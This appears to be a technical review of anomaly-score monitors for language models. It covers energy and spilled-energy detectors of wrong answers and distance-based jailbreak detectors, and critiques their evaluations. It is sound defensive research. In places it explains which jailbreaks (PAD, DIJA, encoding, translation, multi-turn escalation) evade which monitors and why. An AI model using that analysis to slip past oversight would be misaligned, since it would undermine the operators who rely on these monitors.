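Training can also set energy levels directly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier to keep the energy of normal images below one limit and the energy of a large collection of other web images above another. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, this raised the average detection rate from 67% to 97%.

### What the level of the logits adds to the probabilities

Suppose a language model has three possible next tokens and produces one of these two sets of logits:

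| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 1, 0 | 15, 11, 10 |
| Sum of exponentials | 152 | 3.35 million |
| Probabilities | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 |
| Logit energy | −5.02 | −15.02 |

The model would write the same text with the same probabilities in both cases. The difference of 10 in energy is informative only if training makes the level of the logits depend on the input.

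Negative energy equals the average logit plus the average surprisal of all possible tokens, with each token counted equally. This is 2 + 3.02 in the first case and 12 + 3.02 in the second. The average surprisal, 3.02, can be computed from the probabilities alone, so the average logit is the only information that energy adds to the probabilities at each step. If an energy score beats surprisal in an experiment, the average logit may be responsible, but the score may also just be weighting the same probabilities in a better way.

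Next-token training minimises the surprisal of the actual next token, and surprisal does not depend on the average logit. If the first token in the example is the right one, each training step pushes its logit up in proportion to 0.02444 and pushes the others down in proportion to 0.01787 and 0.00657. These pushes sum to zero for any set of logits, so training does not push the average logit directly. The average can still drift, because the same weights produce all the logits and adjusting them for one logit affects the others.

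Each logit is the dot product of the model's final vector and one row of the output matrix. Subtracting the average row from every row of a trained model's output matrix therefore shifts all the logits at a given position by the same amount, making their average zero. The edited model gives every text the same probability as the original, so it generates text identically and does equally well on the training objective, but its energy scores are different.

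Next-token training does not guarantee that the level of the logit energy is meaningful. The level may still correlate with unusual input, for instance because strange text changes the direction of the final vector, but a builder has to test for this on the specific model and again after each retraining. Some training recipes also alter the level deliberately. Google trained PaLM with a small penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator, which pulls every logit energy towards zero.

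Language models also don't need energy to estimate how likely an input is, as image classifiers do, because they already assign a probability to any text, which is the product of its token probabilities. Logit energy gives a second estimate of the same quantity, and spilled energy is based on the difference between the two.

### Why two consecutive energies should match

*Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, ICLR 2026) proposes detecting wrong answers from logits alone. Let z(i) be the logit of the token the model writes at step i, and let L(i) be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits at that step. The logit energy is −L(i), and the token's surprisal is L(i) − z(i).

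The argument compares two ways of writing the same probability. By the rules of probability, the chance of the next token is a fraction: the probability of the text with the token, divided by the probability of the text without it. The softmax is also a fraction, exp(z(i)) over exp(L(i)). Minut and colleagues match the two fractions top to top and bottom to bottom. On this reading, exp(z(i)) stands for the probability of the text up to and including token i. One step later that same text is the prefix, and exp(L(i+1)) now stands for its probability. The model has produced two values for one quantity, so they should be equal. Spilled energy is the difference:

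ΔE(i) = z(i) − L(i+1)

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Italy is" and the logits are 12 for Rome, 9 for Milan and 8 for Turin. If the model writes Rome and its next logits are 11, 8 and 7, then L(i+1) is 11.07 and the spilled energy is 12 − 11.07, or 0.93. If the next token is Milan instead and the same logits follow, the spilled energy is −2.07. Each token's score is available only after the next forward pass, so a monitor runs one token behind the model.

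The weak step is matching the two fractions, because equal fractions can have different numerators, as 2/4 and 3/6 do. The paper's appendix proves that the normalising constants for the numerator and denominator agree within one step, but the argument needs the values to agree across steps. Minut and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the architecture or the training loss forces this, and in their conference slides they attribute the mismatch to the missing constraint. They still hold that the values should be equal if the model has learned its task correctly.

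A model's spilled energy can take any value without changing its token probabilities, because those probabilities depend only on differences between logits at the same step. The table gives the spilled energy for Rome and Milan in three versions of the example model.

| Version | Rome | Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.93 | −2.07 |
| Next step's logits shifted until the values match | 0 | 0 |
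| Log-probabilities used as logits | −0.07 | −3.07 |

The probabilities of Rome and Milan do not change across the three versions. In the second version, the wrong answer has no spilled energy. In the third, L is always zero, so the spilled energy is minus the surprisal.

Substituting the surprisal s(i) into the definition gives a general relation:

ΔE(i) = −s(i) + L(i) − L(i+1)

Spilled energy is the fall in L from one step to the next, minus the token's surprisal. For it to be zero at every step, L would have to fall by each token's surprisal, which adds up to 3,000 over 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 3. Models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen rescale the final vector before computing the logits, which keeps the logits within a limited range, so L cannot fall that far. Over a long text, the changes in L nearly cancel, and the average spilled energy approaches the negative of the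 average surprisal, whether the text is true or false.

A mismatch therefore does not imply an error. It can only correlate with one, and experiments have to show how strongly.

The paper defines spilled energy first in terms of the two energies and then in terms of logits, with opposite signs. The formula above and the slides use the second version. Using the wrong sign when reproducing the score turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The score also depends on temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax to make sampling more or less random. Halving all the logits in the Rome example cuts the spilled energy from 0.93 to 0.19 although the answer is the same, so the builder should compute the score at one fixed temperature.

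### Locating and pooling the answer tokens

Minut and colleagues found that spilled energy produces false alarms on punctuation and on words at the start of a sentence. Many continuations are plausible at these positions, so the logits are spread out even when the text is correct. They therefore score only the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in "The capital of Italy is Rome."

For tasks with a fixed set of labels, a string search finds the answer tokens. For open questions, a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, reads the question and the full response and copies out the short answer. The program checks that this string occurs in the response. If five attempts produce no valid string, the experimenters drop the case.

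When the responses came from Mistral-Instruct, this procedure succeeded for 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the reported results leave out up to 13% of responses. A deployed monitor would have to handle these responses too, and those that never give a clear answer may well be among the ones an operator wants to catch. The extra model call also makes the full method take more compute than a single forward pass on open questions, even though the formula needs only logits.

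Much of spilled energy's performance comes from locating the answer. Averaged over four models and nine benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.73 with the answer located, which the paper reports as a 24% improvement. Without this step, the AUROC would be 0.49, about chance, if the improvement is 24 percentage points, or 0.59 if it is a relative gain. Raw logits gained only 9% from the same step.

An answer with several tokens yields several values, which have to be combined into one score. Minut and colleagues tried the minimum, the maximum, the mean, the last token and the token after the answer, and recommend the minimum. With the formula above, the minimum selects the token whose logit is furthest below the next step's L.

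On IMDB, a collection of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the answer is a single word, so its minimum and maximum are the same value and both pooling options should give the same AUROC. Instead, the two AUROCs for spilled energy on LLaMA-3-Instruct are 0.477 and 0.523, which sum to 1, and those for logit energy sum to 1 on all six models. The minimum and maximum options probably also differ in which end of the scale they treat as suspicious. If so, picking the better option after seeing the results also picks the direction of the score, which requires labelled answers even for a method with no training step.

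Whether high or low logit energy signals a wrong answer can depend on the model. Minut and colleagues, who call it marginal energy, test it as a standalone score. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the maximum had an AUROC of 0.90 on LLaMA-3-Instruct and 0.96 on base Mistral, but 0.11 on base LLaMA-3 and 0.18 on Mistral-Instruct. All four are far from 0.5, the value for guessing, but the last two are below it, which means the direction is reversed on those models. An operator who took the direction from one model and applied it to another could flag mostly answers that are correct.

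### Wrong sums and nine benchmarks

The first experiment used sums of 13-digit integers. The experimenters paired each correct result with an incorrect one, made by adding a random offset of 1,000 to 10,000 in the easy version, 100 to 1,000 in the medium version and 1 to 10 in the hard version. They tested models with seven or eight billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Spilled energy separated correct from incorrect results more clearly than raw logits or logit energy did, especially in the hard version.

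But the experimenters inserted these mistakes. A model that can do the sum will usually give an inserted wrong digit a low probability, so surprisal might have detected the wrong digits just as well. A model's own mistakes are harder to detect because the model usually gave them a high probability when it wrote them.

The nine benchmarks use mistakes that models actually made. They cover trivia, questions that need several facts, films, mathematics, pronouns, inference between sentences and film reviews. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine. The last column shows results for p(true), a baseline in which the model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct.

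| Model | Spilled energy | Logit energy, better pooling | Raw logit, maximum | p(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-3-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-Instruct 1B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.57 | – |
| Gemma-Instruct 4B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.56 | – |

Spilled energy has the best average on four of the six models, and logit energy has the best on the other two. The raw logit looks weak partly because the main comparison uses only maximum pooling for it. The appendix also reports minimum pooling for base LLaMA-3, where the raw logit scores 0.73 and spilled energy 0.69. This contradicts the paper's claim that spilled energy consistently outperforms logit confidence.

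The comparison omits surprisal. Spilled energy is minus the surprisal plus the change in L, so it should be compared with the surprisal of the same answer tokens, pooled in the same way, to test whether adding the change in L improves detection. Without that baseline, the results cannot show that the mismatch between energies contributes anything.

Minut and colleagues also compare spilled energy with trained probes like those Orgad and colleagues published in 2025. Each probe is trained on labelled answers to one benchmark and tested on all nine. The paper's averages for unseen datasets include the dataset each probe was trained on. The third column below gives the LLaMA-3-Instruct results without those cases.

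| Benchmark | Spilled energy | Probe trained on another dataset | Probe trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with context | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Movies | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| MNLI | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Math | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Winobias (pronouns) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
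| IMDB | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The probes transfer poorly, and on average spilled energy clearly beats a probe trained on a different task. On the four factual question sets, it also beats probes trained on the same data. On the other five datasets, a probe trained with suitable labels is far better, and on the pronoun tasks and film reviews, spilled energy is no better than a transferred probe. An operator running a trivia service without labels has some reason to try spilled energy, but it would be useless for sentiment classification.

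The method's results differ greatly between benchmarks. This is a serious weakness for someone monitoring one particular service, who cannot tell from the score beforehand whether the service resembles TriviaQA or IMDB. The paper attributes the differences to the method's lack of training and denies that they are a weakness. Its list of failures also gives little guidance, because it includes Buzz Aldrin as the first person on the Moon and 10 as the square root of 64, although the method does well on factual questions and long sums.

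### Other scores called energy

In several other detectors, "energy" refers to quantities that have little in common. *HalluField* (2025), for example, applies ideas from thermodynamics to how the energy and entropy of possible answers change with temperature.

| Score | What it computes | Tested on | Extra sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit energy | Minus the log of the summed exponentials of the logits | Foreign images; wrong answers | No | No |
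| Spilled energy | A token's logit minus the next step's L | Wrong answers | No, but a second model locates open answers | No |
| Semantic Energy | Logit-based energies of answers grouped by meaning | Wrong answers | Yes | No |
| HalluField | Changes in energy and entropy across temperatures | Wrong answers | Yes | No |
| HalluSAE | An energy based on sparse-autoencoder features | Wrong answers | No | Yes |
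| ELCD | Energy from a small network on final-layer activations | Responses that break system instructions | No, but one more forward pass | Yes, with labels |
| Diffusion signals | Balance of refusal and compliance words, and speed of change in the logits | Jailbreaks | No | No |

In language models, researchers tested the first five scores only for detecting wrong answers. The ELCD experiment is the closest to a test on misbehaviour, because ELCD is meant to detect responses that break the operator's instructions. The diffusion signals are meant to detect jailbreaks. None of these experiments involved deception or reward hacking.

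*Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ELCD, a detector for conflicts between the operator's system instruction and a user's request, such as when the operator demands JSON (a structured data format) and the user asks for plain prose. After the model has finished its response, another forward pass over the conversation yields the final-layer activations. ELCD joins the last token's activation vector to the average vector of the response and feeds both into a small network with two outputs. The energy is minus the log of the summed exponentials of those two outputs. This is the same formula as logit energy, but applied to the small network's outputs instead of the language model's logits.

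The network learns from pairs of one compliant response, with energy E(n), and one that violates the instruction, with energy E(d). Its loss is

max(0, 1 + E(n) − E(d))

The loss is zero once the violating response's energy is at least 1 higher than the compliant response's. Here the energy level is meaningful because ELCD is trained on labelled examples. In this literature's terms, ELCD is a trained probe that computes its final score with an energy formula.

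On Mistral-7B, at a threshold that catches 95% of violations, the false-alarm rate was 2.67% for the kinds of instruction in the training data and 16.59% for new kinds. The training instructions cover constraints such as length, language, letter case and forbidden words. An operator could check these by running the rule-based program that supplied the labels, so the detector's value depends on instructions that no simple rule can check, and 16.59% is the more relevant figure.

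Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study diffusion language models in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*. These models start with a fully masked response and fill in its positions over many steps, in any order. Before the first step, they already have a probability for every token at every position. The paper's first signal, the step-0 ratio, divides the total probability of 36 refusal tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot", by that of 32 compliance tokens, such as "sure" and "here", and a high ratio counts as a warning. The logarithm of this ratio is the energy gap between refusing and complying.

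The experimenters compared harmful requests from two standard collections with 450 harmless prompts, 250 of which resemble harmful ones on the surface. These are the AUROCs of the step-0 ratio:

| Input | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request without an attack | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Anchoring, which inserts harmful tokens during generation | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| PAD, which plants connecting phrases in the response | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
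| DIJA, which mixes harmful text with masked gaps | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The score detects plain harmful requests, which the model is likely to refuse anyway. It also detects anchoring, because that attack begins only after the ratio is measured. PAD and DIJA change the starting point and make compliance words more probable, so the score rates these jailbreaks as safer than harmless prompts. For DIJA, which shifts the ratio most, the score ranks almost everything in the wrong order.

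Bach and colleagues add two signals that track how fast the logits change during generation. They derive a lower bound on this change for any response that crosses from refusal to compliance. This bound grows with the square of the energy gap and is higher for faster crossings. The combined detector raises an alarm if any of the three signals exceeds its threshold, and each signal gets a third of the permitted false-alarm rate. In their stress tests of known attacks, every version that evaded all three signals also failed to produce harmful content. The bound alone does not ensure this result for new attacks, because a threshold can detect the guaranteed change only if the logits change less in harmless responses.

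## Measuring distance from normal activations

A distance score uses the activations inside the model, whereas surprisal and energy scores use only the logits. The builder records where normal cases lie in activation space, and the monitor measures how far each new case is from them.

### From a reference set to a score

The builder starts by collecting a reference set of normal cases. Any kind of input missing from this set may look abnormal later, so the set for a railway chatbot should include the languages, typing errors and pasted timetables that its users send. Harmful cases included in the set may later look normal. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) treated the preferred replies from a collection of human ratings as normal and the rejected replies as abnormal. The preferred replies contained a lot of profanity, and no method did much better than chance,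 with AUROCs of about 0.5.

Next, the builder chooses a layer and a token position, commonly a middle layer and the last token of the prompt. The vector there can contain information from the whole prompt and is available before the reply begins. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, which studies models that accept both images and text, reports better detection from the last token than from an average over all tokens or a combination of the last five. To choose the layer, the experimenters ran each model on pairs of almost identical prompts, one harmless and one harmful, and ranked the layers by how widely they separated the two. Middle layers ranked highest. This procedure needs labelled harmful prompts, so a builder who has none must fix the layer in advance.

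A few hundred examples are too few to estimate how 4,096 numbers vary together, so many builders reduce the vectors first. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions in which the reference set varies most, but it can discard directions that a detector needs. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied the 512-dimensional activations of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The nine directions with the most variance accounted for about 70% of the total and were enough to classify the photographs with 94.1% accuracy. For detecting pictures of house numbers, however, distances along those nine gave an AUROC of 0.88, while distances along the other 503 gave 0.94, as good as using all 512. Normal photographs vary so little along these minor directions that even a small deviation there is unusual.

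After reducing the vectors, the builder estimates the mean and spread of the reference set. The score for a new case is its distance from that set.

### Mahalanobis distance and shrinkage

Plain distance treats every direction alike. Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation against the reference set's own variation in that direction:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the new activation vector and μ is the mean of the reference set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows the variance of each coordinate and which coordinates rise and fall together. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula squares each coordinate's deviation from μ, divides it by that coordinate's variance, adds up the results and takes the square root.

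Suppose the activations have only two coordinates, with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1.

| Point | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | √(16/4) = 2 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | √(16/1) = 4 |

The first point is two standard deviations from the mean and the second is four, so the second is much more surprising.

Using the covariance matrix also helps detect unusual combinations of coordinates. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03 and (1, −1) has a distance of 4.47. Each coordinate of (1, −1) is ordinary on its own, but the two almost always move together in the reference set. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 harmless texts with 2,000 toxic ones, using vectors from a text encoder, and found an AUROC of 0.73 for plain distance and 0.94 for Mahalanobis distance.

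Normal cases lie further from the mean in higher dimensions, so a Mahalanobis distance means little by itself. A distance of 16 would be extremely unusual in two dimensions but is typical in 256. The builder therefore has to compare each score with the scores of normal cases.

Estimating Σ becomes impossible without a correction when the dimensions outnumber the examples. A covariance matrix computed from n examples has at most n − 1 directions with any variance. With 414 examples of 4,096 numbers each, at least 3,683 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The formula would divide by zero along all of them, although real inputs surely vary there. Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

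Σ(shrunk) = (1 − λ)Σ + λvI

In this formula, v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the estimated variances are 4 and 0, then v is 2, and a λ of 0.1 changes them to 3.8 and 0.2. A new case one unit from the mean in the second direction then gets a distance of 2.24 instead of infinity. As λ grows, the score becomes more like Euclidean distance. A standard method by Ledoit and Wolf chooses λ from the data.

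Shrinkage makes the calculation possible, but it gives the same variance to all 3,683 directions missing from the reference set, so it adds no information about them. Reference examples also still score as more normal than new cases of the same kind, because only new cases can deviate along those directions. A threshold should therefore be based on normal cases left out of the estimate.

### Nearest neighbours and local outlier factor

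A single mean describes a reference set badly if the set has several clusters. For example, if a service handles both billing questions and requests for stories, the mean may lie between the two groups, where no normal input falls. An abnormal input there would get a low anomaly score.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by measuring the distance from the new case to the k-th closest example in the reference set. A small k makes the score sensitive to single odd examples, and increasing k reduces their effect. The monitor has to store the reference vectors and search them for each new case, but it doesn't need a covariance estimate.

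This score still has trouble with clusters of different density. Billing questions may lie close together while story requests are spread out, so an ordinary story request can be further from its neighbours than a very odd billing question. Local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around a case with the density around its neighbours. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each reference example b, find its k-distance, the distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
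2. Define the reach from a to b as the larger of two numbers, the distance between them and the k-distance of b.
3. Define the density at a as 1 divided by the average reach from a to its k nearest neighbours.
4. Divide the average density at those neighbours by the density at a.

A LOF near 1 means the case is about as crowded as its neighbours, and higher values mean it is more isolated. For example, suppose k is 2 and the reference set has a dense group at 0, 1 and 2 and a loose group at 100, 110 and 120.

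| New case | Distance to second-nearest neighbour | Density at the case | Average density at its neighbours | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.222 | 0.583 | 2.63 |
| 130 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 1.17 |

Nearest-neighbour distance ranks the case at 130 as more abnormal than the case at 6. LOF reverses the ranking because the case at 130 fits the spacing of the loose group, while the case at 6 is well outside the dense group.

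### From image classifiers to assistants

Lee, Lee and colleagues introduced the modern form of the Mahalanobis score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Their method, developed on image classifiers, computes a mean for each class, such as cats or lorries, and one covariance matrix that all classes share. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean.

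To check whether the classes matter, Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the separate class means with a single mean for all training images, and the AUROC for house numbers stayed at 0.939. Using a single mean suits language models, whose normal inputs have no natural list of classes.

The full method of Lee and colleagues also uses a small classifier to combine distances from several layers. Kamoi and Kobayashi show that its performance can depend heavily on the abnormal examples used for tuning. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the normal set, the method detected TinyImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.97, but this fell to 0.72 on abnormal data that the tuning had not covered. Much of the benefit of combining layers may therefore disappear on new kinds of abnormal input.

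Bai, Jones and colleagues applied distance scores to assistants in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They used the activations from ordinary helpful requests as the reference set and rejected requests whose activations were too far from it. They wanted to turn away strange and harmful requests using few or no examples of harmful ones, and several recent jailbreak detectors are designed to do the same.

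### A near-perfect result and its test set

The study of Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS) began with two simple distance measures, both fitted only to 414 harmless questions about images from the MM-Vet-v2 benchmark. The normal test cases were the remaining fifth of the benchmark, about 100 questions, and the attacks came from three jailbreak collections. The experimenters took activations from layer 16 of LLaVA, the monitored model, and for comparison from FLAVA, a separate image-and-text model.

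| Method | Source of the signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA, monitored | 0.994 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, k = 3 | LLaVA, monitored | 0.964 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA, second model | 0.977 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, k = 3 | FLAVA, second model | 0.887 |
| JailDAM | CLIP, second model | 0.955 |
| GradSafe | LLaVA gradients | 0.851 |

Mahalanobis distance on the monitored model's own activations beat every published detector in the comparison. But all of the normal cases and none of the attacks came from MM-Vet-v2, so a score that only detected MM-Vet-v2 questions would have done just as well.

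The experimenters then added harmless inputs from other sources, including medical images with questions. They ran this test on JailDAM, which learns to compress and reconstruct vectors from harmless inputs and flags inputs whose vectors it reconstructs poorly.

| Test of JailDAM | AUROC | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmless data | 0.91 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| With unfamiliar harmless data | 0.71 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

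Precision is the share of flagged inputs that were attacks. The detector still caught nearly all attacks, but more than four in ten of its alarms were now false. The near-perfect scores on LLaVA may not drop by the same amount, because JailDAM uses a different model's vectors and does not use Mahalanobis distance. But the same cause applies to them, since they were also fitted only to harmless inputs from one benchmark.

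### Distances in a second model

Other detectors compute their distances in a separate model, so they don't need access to the assistant's activations. The same is true of a perplexity filter that uses its own scoring model.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed *AdaptiveGuard* after working with an Australian toll-road company on its customer-service assistant. The guard is a GPT-2 classifier with 137 million parameters that labels each prompt safe or unsafe before the assistant receives it. The distance score is the Mahalanobis distance from the guard's second-to-last-layer activations, averaged over all tokens, to the mean of the safe prompts or the mean of the unsafe ones, whichever is nearer.

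The reference set contains 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all under 100 characters. A short, plain request for help with a crime therefore counts as normal, and the classifier has to detect it. The distance score is meant to detect new attack formats. Yang and colleagues trained the guard on 17,176 jailbreak prompts so that its outputs would separate them from ordinary prompts. They excluded jailbreaks when estimating the means and covariance, but the training also shapes the activations, so the score still depends on attack examples.

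The test set had 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts from the same dataset as the reference set. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the reference distances, the score detected 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, compared with 1% of the reference prompts. One would expect a higher rate on new prompts when the threshold is computed from the same examples as the mean and covariance.

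The ten kinds of jailbreak include requests encoded in Base64, requests translated into Zulu and long role-play templates. A detector that flagged everything except short English prompts would catch most of them. An experimenter could check whether the score detects more than unusual formats and languages by applying the same ten transformations to harmless questions. If harmless questions in Zulu are as far from normal activations as harmful ones in Zulu, the score is responding to the language rather than the harmful content.

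This matters more than usual for AdaptiveGuard because each flagged prompt triggers an update of the classifier. In the experiments, the guard reached its best detection rate on a new kind of attack after a median of two updates. These used only flagged prompts that really were jailbreaks. In deployment, harmless prompts would also trigger updates, and unless someone labelled them correctly, the guard could learn to block all Zulu prompts.

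T3, the detector in *Trust The Typical*, is fitted only to harmless texts and uses three separate text encoders instead of the monitored model's activations. For each encoder, it draws a ball around each text's embedding, reaching as far as its nearest neighbours, and records how the new text's neighbourhood overlaps with the harmless reference set. A model fitted to the same reference set then turns these measurements into an anomaly score. The table gives results for one version of T3, which uses about 40,000 harmless prompts as its reference set.

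| Harmful texts | AUROC | False alarms when 95% are detected |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive social-media posts (OffensEval) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% |

The score does best on offensive posts, which differ from ordinary instructions in style as well as content. On the last three sets, catching 95% of the harmful prompts means flagging about half or more of the harmless ones. Ganguly and colleagues also tested a jailbreak that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-sounding study questions. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on it, so fluent wording alone doesn't defeat the method.

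The best figures also depend on scoring prompts in batches. Half of T3's measurements compare a prompt with the other prompts in the test set. When the experimenters removed these measurements, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35% on four benchmarks. A monitor that scores each prompt as it arrives can't make these comparisons, so its false-alarm rate would likely be closer to the higher range. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues also depended on batches.

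### Harmless inputs from outside the reference set

The main weakness of distance scores, as with other anomaly scores, is that unfamiliar inputs may be harmless. A one-class score, which models only normal cases, can be the same for a radiologist's question and a jailbreak.

In one experiment, Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the reference set and texts on philosophy, literature and cooking as the abnormal cases. Nearly every method separated the two groups, often almost perfectly. The same scores would be useful to an operator who wants to keep a mathematics tutor on its subject, but an operator who wants to catch attacks would count every flagged recipe as a false alarm.

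Results that look like broad generalisation can hide this failure. T3 detected harmful prompts in 14 languages with AUROCs of about 0.98, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has the same geometric signature in every language. But they took the harmless prompts for this comparison from the reference corpus, which they describe as English, so a detector that flagged every German prompt would score just as well on the German part of the test. The AUROC above 0.99 on policy violations in code has the same problem, because the harmless prompts there were general instructions. To show that T3 detects harm in these cases, it would have to be tested on harmless prompts in the same languages and on harmless code.

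The builder should test the finished detector on several groups of harmless inputs that were not used to build it. Each group should differ from the reference set in one respect, such as subject, language, length or format. The builder should measure the false-alarm rate separately for each group, because a pooled rate can hide failures. Suppose the detector flags 1% of 1,000 familiar prompts and 60% of 50 medical ones. The pooled rate is only 3.8%, but a hospital using the detector would get false alarms on most of its medical prompts.

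The builder should also compute the AUROC between the attacks and each unfamiliar harmless group. If it is close to 0.5, no threshold will separate the two. Adding the group to the reference set will stop most of the false alarms, but it also makes similar attacks look normal. For example, adding harmless Base64 text makes the monitor less likely to flag a harmful request in Base64. A harmless change of topic also moves the activations, so distances meant to detect a change in the model's own behaviour need the same care.

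### Subtracting the distance to known attacks

RCS addresses the problem by adding examples of attacks. It measures how far a new input is from the nearest group of harmless examples and subtracts the distance to the nearest group of harmful ones:

s(x) = D(x, harmless) − D(x, harmful)

Suppose a medical question and a jailbreak both lie 12 units from the harmless examples. Their one-class scores are the same. If the medical question is 15 units from the known attacks and the jailbreak is 6, their contrastive scores are 12 − 15 = −3 and 12 − 6 = +6.

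RCS takes activations from the monitored model and uses a small network to compress each vector from about 4,096 numbers to 256 before measuring any distance. Training keeps examples from the same dataset together and pushes harmless and harmful examples apart. Attack examples therefore influence the choice of layer, the compression and the distances, which makes RCS a supervised detector even though its last step is a distance formula.

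The experimenters tested it on equal numbers of harmless and harmful inputs, some with images, from a mix of sources. They trained on two families of attack from one large jailbreak collection and tested on a third. They also built a version of JailDAM that models harmful inputs as well as harmless ones. The table shows averages, using the layer with the highest AUROC for each RCS method.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
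|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, harmless examples only | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM, with attack examples | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| RCS, Mahalanobis, LLaVA | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| RCS, nearest neighbour, LLaVA | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| RCS, Mahalanobis, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| RCS, nearest neighbour, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |

The two JailDAM rows give the cleanest estimate of what attack examples add, because both use the same underlying vectors. Adding the examples raises the AUROC by 0.13 and, at the chosen thresholds, catches more attacks but hardly reduces false alarms. RCS ranks inputs better still, but its false-alarm rates of 10% to 24% would be far too high for most services. The experimenters set the thresholds on data held back from the training sources, and evidently those thresholds did not suit the new sources.

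Using attack examples also makes detection depend on known attacks again. The experimenters tested RCS on conversations that begin innocently and turn harmful over several messages. Both versions failed to detect these conversations when the training data contained none, but detection improved dramatically when it included five to ten. As with SPD, retraining helps only after someone has discovered the new attack.

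The subtraction can also fail on unfamiliar harmless inputs. Suppose that along one direction the harmless examples have mean 0 and variance 1, while the known attacks have mean 3 and variance 4. A harmless input at −10 lies on the opposite side from the attacks. But its Mahalanobis distance is 10 from the harmless group and 13/2 = 6.5 from the attacks, so its score is +3.5 and the monitor flags it as an attack. Any sufficiently distant input will appear closer to whichever group is more spread out. Nearest-neighbour distances don't have this defect, which may be one reason they produced fewer false alarms in the table.

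In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of subtraction while the monitored model writes its reply. They argue that an attacker can disguise a prompt, but that the model's activations must move towards harmful content once it starts giving harmful instructions. In their measurements, activations for jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those for harmless prompts at the end of the prompt, then drifted away during the reply. The drift began almost at once in Vicuna but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2.

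TrajGuard computes a mean and a covariance matrix for the activations of 8,000 harmless instructions, and does the same for 10,000 harmful ones. At every new token, it measures the Mahalanobis distance to each group in eight layers and takes the difference. It averages this difference over layers and recent tokens, and raises an alarm when the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. Liu and colleagues call the method training-free because they train no network, but it needs labelled harmful instructions, and they also use jailbreak activations to choose the eight layers.

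An alarm pauses the reply, and the monitored model then checks whether the text so far is harmful. On a test set of everyday instructions and harmless questions that sound dangerous, the distances alone added 18.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, and this check cut the increase to 1.0 point. Everyday instructions triggered the check 0.06 times per query, compared with 0.47 times for the dangerous-sounding questions. The distance score therefore often flagged alarming vocabulary where there was no harmful intent, even with 10,000 harmful examples for comparison.

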